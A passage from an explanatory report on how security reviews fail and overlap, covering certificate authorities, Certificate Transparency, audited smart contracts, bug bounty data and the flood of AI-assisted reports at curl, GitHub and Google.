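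DigiNotar discovered the problem on July 19, after repairing a broken automated check. It cancelled the false certificates it knew about, hired outside security specialists, and by the end of July believed it had contained the attack. ENISA criticises the company for not promptly telling its customers or the authorities.

DigiNotar had missed a false certificate for Google's websites. In August an attacker used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. The attack became public on August 28, when a Gmail user posted a warning from the Chrome browser on a Google help forum. Chrome had a check for Google's own certificates that the general rules did not require. DigiNotar was bankrupt by September 20.

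ENISA notes that DigiNotar had no antivirus protection, weak administrator passwords and insufficient logging, despite its yearly audits. *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates* (Frantzen, 2011) reports that the Dutch telecommunications regulator also found that DigiNotar had broken the standard on several points. Frantzen adds that an outside report of July 27, a month before the Gmail user's post, had apparently found nothing wrong at the company. The regulator named PricewaterhouseCoopers as the regular auditor but did not say who wrote that report.

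These facts don't show whether anyone was captured or negligent. The regular audit may also have been too narrow. PricewaterhouseCoopers certified a management system, and an auditor can approve a company's procedures without trying to break into its network.

#### Symantec, 2015 to 2017

In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's knowledge. Symantec investigated and reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the website owners' permission. Google then found several more in public logs within a few minutes, according to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015). When Symantec looked again, it found another 164 certificates covering 76 web addresses, and 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered.

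Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* traces the test certificates back to 2009, though those for unregistered addresses did not break industry rules until April 2014. The auditors' report for 2015 mentioned the test certificates, but it covered a period that ended after Google had exposed them.

The auditors did give one useful warning when they reported, two years in a row, that Symantec lacked proper audits for some outside organisations that could issue certificates under its authority. Mozilla, which decides which authorities its Firefox browser accepts, acknowledges that it raised no objection when it received the 2015 reports. More reviewers would not have helped if nobody acted on their findings.

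Symantec also divided its 2016 audit into two periods. The first report listed many of the previous year's problems, and the second was mostly clean. Mozilla suspected that Symantec wanted to avoid one critical report for the whole year. Symantec replied that some repairs had taken until the middle of 2016. Whatever the reason, a company that can choose the period of an audit has some of the same power as one that can choose the auditor.

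The next discovery also came from outside. According to Symantec, Andrew Ayer reported suspicious certificates from CrossCert, a Korean partner, on January 19, 2017. His message, kept in Mozilla's *Symantec* incident record, linked to entries in a public database. Some listed the certificate's owner as "test" in "test, Korea", and Ayer doubted that such an organisation existed.

Investigators confirmed 127 improper certificates from CrossCert. By March, Google said at least 30,000 certificates were affected. That is close to the total that Symantec's four partners had issued, so it probably includes many certificates that had not been shown to be false but whose checks were unreliable.

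CrossCert had its own auditor, Symantec read that auditor's reports, and KPMG audited Symantec. But CrossCert had narrowed its audit to save money, leaving out some of the certificates it could issue, and Symantec did not notice until 2017. Another partner, Certsuperior, had used an unlicensed auditor until 2016. Symantec relied mainly on these audits to supervise its partners. Symantec said that KPMG had focused on whether Symantec had received the partners' audit reports, what opinions they contained and how Symantec planned to fix any problems. KPMG's review therefore depended on the partners' auditors having done their work properly.

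Symantec blamed CrossCert's auditor for missing some of the problems. Mozilla replied that the poor audits at several partners should have alerted Symantec. Both may be right, because the later reviewers added little protection if they only read the first reviewer's conclusions.

Browser makers eventually stopped accepting Symantec's old certificates, but in stages, because Symantec had issued more than 30% of valid certificates in early 2015 and an immediate ban would have disrupted much of the web. Google (2017) scheduled the first ban for a version of Chrome due in spring 2018, and Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. DigiNotar, by contrast, had lost the approval of most browser makers within about a week of the Gmail user's post. As with Symantec, regulators might hesitate to suspend an AI model that much of the economy depended on, even after a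 damning review.

### Certificate Transparency

Ayer and Google could find bad certificates without Symantec's permission because of Certificate Transparency, a system that makes certificates public. It works as follows:

1. An authority submits each certificate to several public logs. A log accepts new entries but is built so that outsiders can detect any attempt to change or remove old ones.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry within a fixed time.
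3. The website sends these timestamps to the visitor's browser along with the certificate.
4. The browser checks the timestamps. Under the current rules in Google's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome requires them from at least two different log operators.
5. Anyone can search the logs. The Certificate Transparency project describes public monitors that regularly contact the logs and look for suspicious certificates, and website owners can look for certificates that they did not request.

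A dishonest log operator might also help an authority hide a false certificate. The explainer *Certificate Transparency* points out that requiring several logs does not solve this if one organisation controls them all. Chrome therefore counts operators as well as logs. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) explains that Chrome's engineers also check that logs are available, include the certificates they promised to publish, and remain consistent over time.

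These logs make a captured auditor less useful to a certificate authority. The auditor can still write a favourable report, but cannot hide a bad certificate that is in the logs. Kofman and Lawarrée warned that two reviewers can agree to lie, but here the authority would have to silence everyone who might search the logs, including competitors and researchers it has never heard of. Auditors also have more reason to be careful when they know that others can check the same evidence.

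Auditors are still needed because the logs show only which certificates an authority has issued, not whether it has weak passwords or an intruder on its network. A public log would have made DigiNotar's false Google certificate easier to find, but it would not have kept the intruder out.

Public evidence is also useless if nobody looks at it. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes twelve certificates that an authority called Fina issued for Cloudflare's internet address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare learned of them only around the beginning of September 2025, when outsiders told it. Red Hot Cyber quotes the company's admission that it had "failed three times". Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, but a large security company had still missed public warnings about its own service,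 much like the players in Diekmann's game who each leave the work to someone else.

AI reviews have no equivalent of a certificate that a browser can reject, so a public log would have to contain something else. It could list every outside review before it starts, with the reviewer's name, the model version and the scope. A developer who hid an unfavourable review would then leave a visible gap in the log. Outsiders still could not check the findings, but reviewer shopping would be much harder. The log would have the same force as Chrome's rule only if a regulator or major customer refused models whose reviews were missing from it.

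### Smart contracts that passed many audits

Several firms often audit the same smart contract. The code is usually public, and a thief who finds a flaw can sometimes steal millions of dollars within minutes. The thefts from Euler, a lending service, and Balancer, an exchange, show why the number of audits can be misleading.

#### Euler, 2023

On March 13, 2023, an attacker took about $197 million from Euler but later returned most of it. Six firms had done ten audits of Euler over two years, according to its chief executive, Michael Bentley. The flaw was in a function that Euler's developers had added in 2022. The function let users give away some of their assets without checking that they could still cover their debts.

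Several of the ten audits took place before this function existed. Omniscia, one of the six firms, wrote in its post-mortem that the function was outside the scope of its work. Sherlock, another of the firms, acknowledged that a reviewer had examined the change in July 2022 and missed the flaw. Only reviews of the new code could have caught the mistake, so Euler's users had much less protection than ten audits would suggest.

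Euler also had a bounty of up to $1 million open during the eight months the flaw was live. No hunter reported it, apparently because no honest hunter had found it. The attacker took nearly 200 times the maximum reward, so a dishonest person who found the flaw had far more to gain by exploiting it than by reporting it.

Sherlock sold financial cover along with its audits, an arrangement similar to the forfeit described earlier. The cover gave it a direct stake in finding flaws, but it still missed the flaw in Euler. After the theft, Sherlock approved a claim of about $4.5 million, only a little more than 2% of Euler's loss.

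#### Balancer, 2025

On November 3, 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer, with early estimates of about $128 million. Balancer listed 11 audits of the version they attacked, by OpenZeppelin, Trail of Bits, Certora and ABDK. It also had an open bug bounty.

The flaw was a rounding error in some of Balancer's "stable pools", which let people exchange assets of similar value. Each error was tiny, but the attackers combined many trades so that the errors added up. Unlike Euler's new function, this part of the system was old, and Trail of Bits had reviewed stable pools in September 2022, in the most recent of the 11 audits.

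Balancer's developers wrote in a code comment that they expected the rounding to have minimal effect. Auditors may have assumed the same, since each error looked harmless by itself. That would be a shared blind spot like those in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but the comment alone is not enough to establish what the auditors thought.

A client comparing AI systems should likewise ask which reviews covered the current version and the relevant part of the system, instead of counting reports. For example, if a model passed five reviews before its developer connected it to customers' email accounts, those reviews would provide little evidence about whether a stranger's message could now make it leak private data.

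#### What the thefts leave unknown

The Euler and Balancer cases don't show how often contracts suffer major thefts despite several audits, because a theft of $100 million makes the news while contracts that lose nothing go unreported. If 50 contracts with several audits had suffered major thefts, the failure rate would be 25% among 200 such contracts and 0.5% among 10,000. Audits also prevent losses that the public never learns about, because developers often fix the flaws before release.

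Comparing audited contracts with unaudited ones would help, but a simple comparison could mislead in either direction. Projects that hold more money can afford more audits but attract more thieves, which would make audits look less effective than they are. Careful developers may both write safer code and buy more audits, which would make audits look more effective than they are. A fair study would compare contracts of similar size, age and complexity, include contracts that suffered no theft, and count only audits that covered the code in use.

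Becker and Milbourn's credit rating study has an advantage over the other cases because it includes companies that repaid their debts as well as those that defaulted. DigiNotar, Symantec, Euler and Balancer are known because something went wrong, so they show how several layers of review can fail but not how often this happens.

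## What the records of bug bounty programmes show

Companies and platforms record who reported each flaw, when, and how much they were paid, so researchers can test some of the models' predictions against years of real reports. Unlike the researchers in Gujarat, they could not assign anything at random. Companies chose their rewards and hunters chose their targets, so a busy programme may differ from a quiet one in many ways that are not recorded.

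### More hunters

Maillart and colleagues compared 35 public programmes on HackerOne, using data up to February 2016. The number of rewarded flaws in a programme rose with its number of hunters, *h*, roughly as *h*^1.10. At that rate, a programme with twice as many hunters as another would have about 2.14 times as many rewarded flaws, slightly more than double.

The models of independent reviewers imply the opposite, because everyone in them searches for the same flaws and each extra reviewer finds fewer new ones. Maillart and colleagues explain their result by describing hunters as complements, not substitutes. In their account, hunters have different skills and try different things, so they find different flaws instead of repeating each other's work. The idea comes from a 1999 theory by Brady, Anderson and Ball, in which each tester uses the software in their own way and exposes faults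 that others would not trigger.

The records also suggest that a hunter soon runs out of flaws they can find in one programme. Based on the paper's fitted curve, only about a third of the hunters who earn 10 rewards from a programme go on to earn 20. The most rewards anyone earned from a single programme is unclear, because the paper gives about 40 in the text but 400 in a figure caption.

Hunters therefore do better by moving between programmes. Maillart and colleagues calculated the expected payoff for a given number of finds by multiplying the total reward by the chance of making that many. Within one programme, the expected payoff is about 27% lower for 20 finds than for ten, because so few hunters reach 20. Across all programmes, it is about 14% higher. They criticise Uber for using its bounty programme to pick hunters for permanent jobs, since people who don't expect an offer may stay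 away, leaving a less varied crowd.

These data can't establish that hunters are complements. Large products attract more hunters and also have more flaws. The data also cover only rewarded reports, so hunters are probably counted only once they have earned a reward. If ten people find the same flaw and the company pays only the first, the data include only one hunter and one flaw. They therefore leave out duplicates, the clearest sign that hunters are substitutes. An exponent close to 1 is not surprising if every hunter counted has found at least one flaw that nobody else was paid for. Larger crowds are also more likely to include one of the rare, very productive hunters, which could push the exponent slightly above 1.

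#### Older programmes

The rate of discoveries falls steeply after a launch, then very gradually. If it falls as *t*^−0.4, a programme receives about 37% of its first year's reports in the first ten weeks. By the end of that year, reports arrive at about a fifth of the first week's rate, and after two years at about a sixth. An old programme is therefore a weaker check than a new one, but it still works.

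Maillart and colleagues also tested whether new programmes draw hunters away from existing ones. In their simplest regression, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Older programmes lost less than younger ones, although the researchers had expected them to lose the most.

Kiran Sridhar's Stanford thesis, *Hacking for Good*, also used HackerOne data and likewise found that new programmes reduce reports to existing ones, but it could not confirm that programmes receive fewer reports as they age. The results may differ because the studies covered different programmes or held different factors constant. For example, a company that adds new products to its programme gives hunters something new to search.

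Maillart and colleagues recommend drawing bug hunters' attention to major updates, perhaps with temporarily higher rewards, to recreate some of the interest of a launch. They also recommend putting more effort into recruiting new hunters than into keeping successful ones.

### Higher rewards

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010. The programme's rewards had hardly changed since 2013, and those for the least important systems stayed the same. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, used internal records to study the effects of the increase. All the authors worked at Google, which gave them data that outsiders can't get but also an interest in the programme's success.

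The records cover 957 distinct security flaws that 487 hunters reported between January 2023 and December 2024. For comparison, Wang and colleagues used two Google programmes whose price lists did not change, one for abuse of Google's products and another, which Google paused in 2026, for open-source software. These programmes received reports of 367 flaws from 199 hunters. The researchers left out flaws from special grants and live events because Google often aims these at its best hunters.

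They measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of flaws found divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. At an elasticity of 1, doubling the reward doubles the number of flaws found, and at 0.2 it raises the number by only 20%.

| | Flaws a month, before | Flaws a month, after | Average reward, before | Average reward, after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
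|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Top tier | 0.33 | 3.33 | $7,417 | $16,626 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| High merit | 1.50 | 5.66 | $5,064 | $11,567 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |
| Comparison programmes | 14.9 | 16.5 | $1,783 | $3,142 | 0.14 (−0.70 to 1.80) |

The top tier covers Google's most important systems, where a flaw could have global effects. Google's staff label reports of exceptional quality "high merit". The number of reports in each group rose much faster than the total, which suggests a company can use higher rewards to direct hunters towards the flaws it cares about most.

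The top-tier elasticity is very imprecise because it is based on few flaws. The monthly averages imply about six in the 18 months before the change and about 20 in the six months after. The interval for high-merit reports includes 1, so the number of these reports may not have risen faster than the reward.

Severity, which measures how much damage an attack could do, responded much less. Google received about 5.6 more flaws a month that its staff rated high or critical, but the elasticity was only 0.26 (0.08 to 0.65). The share of flaws with these ratings rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance. Google's staff assign all three labels, and the July 2024 rules also redrew the categories in the reward table, so changes in labelling may explain part of the shift between tiers.

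Google's estimated spending, the monthly number of flaws multiplied by the average reward, rose from about $53,000 a month before the change to $202,000 after it. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase of 13 flaws a month, each extra flaw cost about $11,500, compared with an average of $1,500 before. Much of the money went on paying more for flaws that hunters would have reported anyway. This may still be good value if the extra flaws include three a month in Google's most important systems.

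#### Did the reward cause the increase?

Google received an average of 12.9 more flaws a month after it raised its rewards, with a 95% interval of 3.9 to 22.0. But this difference would include any growth that was already under way. The comparison programmes grew by 11%. If the main programme had grown at the same rate without higher rewards, it would have received about 39 flaws a month. That growth would not explain about 9 of the 13 extra flaws.

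Wang and colleagues also used a regression discontinuity design. They fitted one line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the counts from July onwards, then measured the gap between the lines at the point of the change. A gradual trend is less likely to explain a sudden jump there. They also checked whether the second line was steeper than the first, because a hunter who starts looking in July may not find anything until autumn.

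For all flaws together, the jump was 13.1 a month (interval −2.5 to 28.6), and the slope rose by 3.7 flaws a month (interval −0.6 to 8.0). Both intervals include zero, so the data don't firmly show that higher rewards increased the total. With only six months of data after the change, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

The evidence is stronger for top-tier flaws. Their monthly number jumped by about two and then kept rising, and neither change is likely to be due to chance. The number of high-merit reports did not clearly jump, but it rose faster after July, which would be consistent with hunters needing time to find and document difficult flaws.

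The total is even harder to interpret because in October 2024 Google moved its cloud products into a separate programme with similar rewards, and the publicity may have attracted bug hunters. Wang and colleagues counted the two programmes as one. When they removed cloud flaws, which had made up about 40% of the programme's reports, the total no longer rose, but the numbers of top-tier and high-merit reports still did. The data without cloud flaws are also hard to interpret, because in December Google offered a large grant that drew top hunters away from the ordinary programme.

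The elasticities also don't isolate the effect of a price change, because they are calculated from the average payment, which depends on which flaws people report as well as on the prices. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% although the price lists stayed the same.

The low elasticity for all flaws does fit earlier evidence. Sridhar's thesis found a median elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 on HackerOne, using a method that tries to separate changes in rewards from other differences between programmes. A company that doubles all its rewards might therefore get only 10% to 20% more reports. Sridhar and a HackerOne data scientist developed the work into a paper, *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021).

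#### Who found the extra flaws

Newcomers accounted for the growth in Google's total. Hunters who had taken part before July 2024 found fewer flaws overall than previously, though some decline is normal as people leave or run out of ideas. The newcomers' share was higher than in both the previous six months and the same months of 2023. Both groups found more top-tier and high-merit flaws, so the reward seems to have redirected experienced hunters as well as attracting new ones.

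The difference came from a small group of very productive newcomers. Few of them had moved over from the comparison programmes, which cover different software. Google did not get many more newcomers each month than before, and most people who submitted a first report still never found a valid flaw.

Other records also show that a few people do much of the work. *Fixing a Hole*, a study discussed in Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), found that the top 1% of hunters submitted flaws to nearly five programmes each, on average, and reported the most critical ones. Trail of Bits sells security reviews, which compete with bounties to some extent, but it is right that averages can mislead. If 90 people earn $10 an hour and 10 earn $1,000, the average is $109, which nobody in the group earns. A company with thousands of registered hunters may similarly depend on a few dozen, and a rival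 can hire them or offer them more money.

The number of reports to Google's main programme kept rising until at least September 2025, but top-tier and high-merit reports tapered off later that year. Hunters may have already found the flaws within their reach. Wang and colleagues don't draw firm conclusions from that period, because hunters had begun using AI tools, other companies had raised their rewards, and Google had added AI products to one of the comparison programmes.

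### Outside hunters and in-house staff

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) is an early study of about three years of rewards for Chrome and Firefox. It is still useful for comparing bounties with employees.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Rewards paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average reward | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
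| Share of patched flaws that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |

Google paid small sums for most flaws and large sums for a few, while Mozilla paid a fixed amount. Google got more than two and a half times as many rewarded flaws for nearly the same money, but this doesn't prove that its payment scheme was better, because Chrome and Firefox had different designs. Firefox had many more critical flaws, which Finifter and colleagues attributed to the way it was built.

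Each programme cost about $190,000 a year. The study, as quoted by Network Computing, estimates the cost of a developer on a browser security team at $150,000 a year, assuming a $100,000 salary plus 50% in overheads. A programme therefore cost about $40,000 a year more than one such developer. According to SecurityWeek, bounty hunters earned 371 rewards for flaws in the version of Chrome that ordinary people used, while the most productive employee found 263 flaws.

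Network Computing reports that bounties were between 2 and 100 times as cost-effective as hiring staff, but savings near the top of that range are unlikely. Outside researchers together found only 1.4 times as many flaws as Google's best employee. Employees can also repair flaws and design better defences, and the cost of rewards excludes the time staff spend checking reports. If checking reports required one full-time employee at $150,000 a year, the total cost of each programme would be about $340,000.

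The low cost to the company also depended on hunters accepting little money. Most people rewarded by either programme received only one reward, and finding flaws for the browsers usually paid less than a full-time job.

When checking a reviewer, cost matters less than whether outsiders find flaws that insiders miss. Atefi and colleagues studied Chromium and Firefox and found significant differences between the kinds of flaws that outside hunters found, those that internal teams found and those that attackers had exploited. This is better evidence that hunters complement a company's staff than a count of reports would be. However, hunters did not concentrate on the kinds of flaws that attackers use, which is a weakness. Atefi and colleagues suggest changing the incentives so that hunters look for more of these flaws and test development versions before flaws reach ordinary users.

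A difference in the kinds of flaws found doesn't prove that employees would have missed a particular flaw, because they might have found it a month later. Wang and colleagues call whether employees would have found the same flaws a major open question for Google's programme too.

### How often people find the same flaw

The rate at which people independently find the same flaw also indicates how much hunters' work overlaps. CERT/CC collects several estimates of it. Among 668 Chrome flaws, Finifter and colleagues identified 15 that more than one party had found independently. Ablon and Bogart studied a private stockpile of unpatched flaws and estimated that, after a year, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7% of them.

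Later estimates of the rediscovery rate were higher. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) used more than 2,600 flaws from several vendors and put the overall rate at 12.7%. A revised version, *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, used more than 4,300 flaws and estimated that between 15% and 20% are rediscovered within a year.

| Study | Flaws examined | Found more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Finifter and colleagues | 668 in Chrome | 2.2% |
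| Ablon and Bogart | A private stockpile | 5.7% after a year |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, released versions | 8.6% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, released versions | 9.3% |
| *Vulnerability Rediscovery* | More than 2,600, several vendors | 12.7% |
| *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* | More than 4,300, several vendors | 15% to 20% within a year |

Part of the variation comes from the software. The first version of the 2017 study found a rate of 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android, Google's phone operating system. The rate also rises with the length of time counted. In the revised version, the rate for Android was 13.9% within 60 days, 20% within 90 days and above 21% within 120 days. Estimates also differ widely for the same product. The revised study gives 12.6% for Chrome within 60 days, more than five times the figure from Finifter and colleagues.

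These rates depend on how carefully a company records duplicates. If an employee closes a second report without linking it to the first, rediscovery looks rarer than it is. Repairs also hide some overlap, because once a flaw is fixed, other hunters can no longer find it. Most estimates predate the wide use of AI tools, which may now lead different hunters to the same flaws.

If outsiders seldom find the same flaws, another reviewer will probably find something new, but each repair also does less to hinder attackers. Suppose a company fixes 100 flaws that bug hunters reported, and an attacker would have had a 10% chance of finding each one. The repairs deprive that attacker of about 10 flaws, or about 20 if the chance was 20%. The real benefit could be larger, because many attackers may be searching, or smaller, because attackers look for different kinds of flaws than bug hunters do.

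### What a platform makes public

Google and Mozilla run their own programmes, but many companies use a platform such as HackerOne. *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022) uses data on 124,172 reports that 14,371 hunters made to 502 organisations through HackerOne between January 2014 and November 2021. The data include only the reports that HackerOne lists publicly, which are about 20% of the total.

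Companies had published the details of only 9% of the listed reports, and a payment was visible for 19%. The median visible payment was $300 and the average was $1,047. These payments totalled just over $25 million across nearly eight years, but HackerOne said its clients paid more than $36 million in 2021 alone. Studies based on the public record therefore leave out most of the money and could easily give a wrong estimate of what hunters earn.

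Companies also choose which reports to publish. Wachs found that a company was about 2 percentage points more likely to disclose a report if it was among the first tenth that the company received on HackerOne, a large difference given an overall disclosure rate of 9%. Wachs suggests that new clients want to show hunters that they are good to work with, and become more selective once they have a reputation. Published reports are therefore a poor sample for judging how a company treats hunters or how serious its flaws are. If an AI developer disclosed a few well-handled reports, outsiders would learn little about the rest.

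Hunters want publicity partly because published work helps them get jobs. About a third of those in the data linked their HackerOne profile to another site, such as a personal page or LinkedIn. Among hunters with at least ten published reports, 79% did. A company that keeps every report secret therefore withholds one of the benefits hunters hope to get from their work.

Over time, hunters concentrated on fewer companies. In the early years, hunters who filed at least two reports in a year averaged between two and three reports per company. By 2020 and 2021, they averaged nearly four. This seems at odds with Maillart and colleagues' finding that hunters benefit from moving between programmes. Perhaps hunters try several programmes and then settle on those that suit their skills and treat them well. They may learn those products better than any newcomer could, but they may also keep overlooking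 the same flaws.

The verdicts in these records are also partly subjective. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) found that staff could reach different decisions on nearly identical bounty reports, and that hunters with better reputations tended to get slightly more favourable decisions. The evidence is preliminary, but it means that a count of valid flaws depends partly on who reported them and who checked them. If a company relaxed its standards when it raised its rewards, the records would show more valid flaws even if hunters had found nothing extra.

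### Unreported flaws and unpaid hours

Bounty records do not include flaws that every hunter missed. Euler's records, for example, contained no sign of the flaw behind the 2023 theft. A company can learn a little about what hunters miss from the flaws its own staff find. If staff find a flaw in code that had been open to hunters for two years, the company knows that no hunter reported it in that time. But this does not reveal flaws that both staff and hunters missed.

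The records also leave out the time people spent searching without success. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) warns that data from programmes give only a limited view of hunters, and Maillart and colleagues could not find public data on the time hunters spent. Suppose 20 hunters each spend 50 hours on a product and one of them earns $10,000. The records show one well-paid hunter, but the group averaged $10 an hour. If the other 19 then give up, the company loses most of its outside testing, but its records don't change.

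Knowing how many hours hunters spent testing would also help a company judge whether a month without reports means its system is sound or nobody looked. Platforms could ask hunters to log their time or say which parts of a product they tested. Hunters who expect no payment have little reason to keep accurate logs unless the company pays for the logs themselves.

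## When report volume exceeds the capacity to check

Bounty programmes take time from both the hunters who write reports and the staff who check them. In 2025 and 2026, AI tools let people produce a plausible report with almost no effort, and several programmes received more reports than their staff could handle.

### The cost of checking

Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, each takes two hours to check, and 5% are valid. Its staff spend 2,000 hours to identify 50 real flaws, or 40 hours per flaw. If 20% are valid, the same work identifies 200 flaws, or 10 hours per flaw.

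Sending a report costs far less than checking it. If an AI tool writes a report for $1 and it has a 1-in-500 chance of winning $1,000, the sender makes an average profit of $1. If an engineer spends two hours checking that report, it might cost the company $150.

Time spent on invalid reports also delays work on real flaws. If each of 1,000 reports takes two hours to check, a company with 1,000 hours can check only half of them. If it can't tell beforehand which ones are valid, about half of the real flaws stay in the queue, which means 25 flaws if 5% of the reports are valid and 100 if 20% are. More valid reports also mean more repair work. If each real flaw takes another 10 hours to fix, checking every report and fixing every flaw takes 2,500 hours when 5% are valid and 4,000 hours when 20% are.

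### How curl's bounty ended

curl is a free program for moving data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. Its bounty opened on HackerOne in April 2019 and did well for years. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and is still a lead developer, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws.

The share of reports that described real security flaws fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025. Stenberg blamed "AI slop", meaning worthless reports written by AI. But obvious slop made up only about 20% of reports in the first half of 2025, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). Most of the invalid reports appeared to be written by people, though Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of them.

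Three or four of the seven people on curl's security team worked on each report, and each person spent between 30 minutes and three hours on it. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours per real flaw when only 5% of reports are valid. Some team members had about three hours a week for curl.

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, to remove the incentive to invent flaws. It also left HackerOne, but went back on March 1, still without rewards, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026). By April the share of confirmed reports had recovered to 15% or 16%. The number of reports had doubled, however, and nearly all of them showed signs of AI use, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

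Ending the rewards may not have caused the improvement, because AI tools were getting better at the same time. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend. Rewards don't fully explain the earlier surge in reports either. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid people for finding flaws, and their report numbers stayed flat or fell slightly in 2025.

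The better reports were harder to cope with than the slop. Curl received 18 reports on one day in May 2026, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of May 18. Later that month, in *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg put the average at more than one a day. If each report took as long to check as in 2025, checking seven a week would take between 10 and 84 hours of work, not counting repairs.

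curl then refused all reports for the month of July. The team feared an avalanche when it reopened, but only seven arrived in the first week, one of them valid, according to the *Daniel's week* email of August 8. Seven a week is close to the spring rate, so people had apparently not saved up a month's worth of findings. Some may have lost interest, in which case the closure also cost curl reports of real flaws.

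### What AI tools find

Figures from AI companies' own searches show how much the valid share depends on what counts as valid. In November 2026 curl received 45 claimed security flaws in one email from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic uses AI to search important open-source software. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
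| Security flaw | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The change recommended in the completely wrong finding would have created the flaw that the finding described. But 41 of the 45 findings (91%) identified a real problem of some kind. curl had recently become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity flaw, so the 11% is not directly comparable with the 15% or 16% in the spring.

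All five confirmed flaws were of low severity, but Luna Tong of Anthropic had already used the scanner in September to find a much more serious one. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The curl team rated it high severity, only the third flaw to get that rating since 2021, and brought its next release forward by two weeks. A programme that rejected all AI-written reports because most were trivial would have rejected this one too.

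Other AI searches of curl found little. Stenberg says a first scan with Mythos, the Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, found one low-severity flaw. An engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on the code and listed 22 issues. According to the *Daniel's week* email of June 12, one of them was a confirmed security flaw.

People have examined curl unusually closely for decades, so other software may contain more flaws for AI to find. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google's PageBreak agent found more than 500 flaws of one common type in the company's own web applications. A reader's comment under Stenberg's April post says that Mozilla fixed 271 defects in Firefox after getting access to Mythos. Another comment quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found every bug Mozilla had seen. Neither total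 includes false alarms, so they don't show how much checking each real flaw required.

AI tools may also make hunters less independent of one another. Stenberg noticed that curl now gets very detailed duplicate reports, as you would expect if many people ask similar models to search the same code. Many hunters who rely on the same model may find little more than one hunter who runs it repeatedly.

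### New rules at GitHub and Google

GitHub, which hosts software projects, first tightened its standards for all bug hunters. In *Raising the bar*, it required a working demonstration of what an attacker could do. It welcomed AI use as long as hunters checked the results, and replaced cash with branded merchandise for reports that led to a fix but showed no significant security impact.

On July 27, 2026, GitHub split its bounty into a public programme and one by invitation. GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) gives the new rates:

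| Severity | Public | By invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A hunter needs one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings to qualify for an invitation. Invited hunters also get faster replies and closer contact with GitHub's engineers. The public rates are at most half of what GitHub paid before, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

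Google also tried stricter standards before it suspended the bug bounty for its open-source software. The programme began in August 2022 and paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). In March 2026 Google began requiring better proof for some reports, such as a reproduction in its automated testing service OSS-Fuzz (CSO Online, 2026, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*). It also stopped paying for some less important flaws.

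On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source software itself. It blamed a sharp rise in automated reports, the "vast majority" of them invalid, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google still accepts reports of supply-chain flaws, which are weaknesses in how it builds and distributes the software. It will process reports that arrived before October, and may accept some reports of cloud software flaws through a separate programme. Bug hunters can also earn money by improving the security of Google's open-source code. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

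In the same month, Stenberg wrote that made-up reports to curl had practically disappeared since the spring. Google may have attracted more of them because it still offered money. Google may also count some reports as invalid that curl would call ordinary bugs, since some of the reports that troubled Google in March described real mistakes in code that never runs.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, also stopped taking new reports, according to SecurityWeek. But Google expected to spend more on bounties in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025, even though it lowered some individual payments, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. OpenAI raised its rewards in November.

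### Why hunters don't check their own findings

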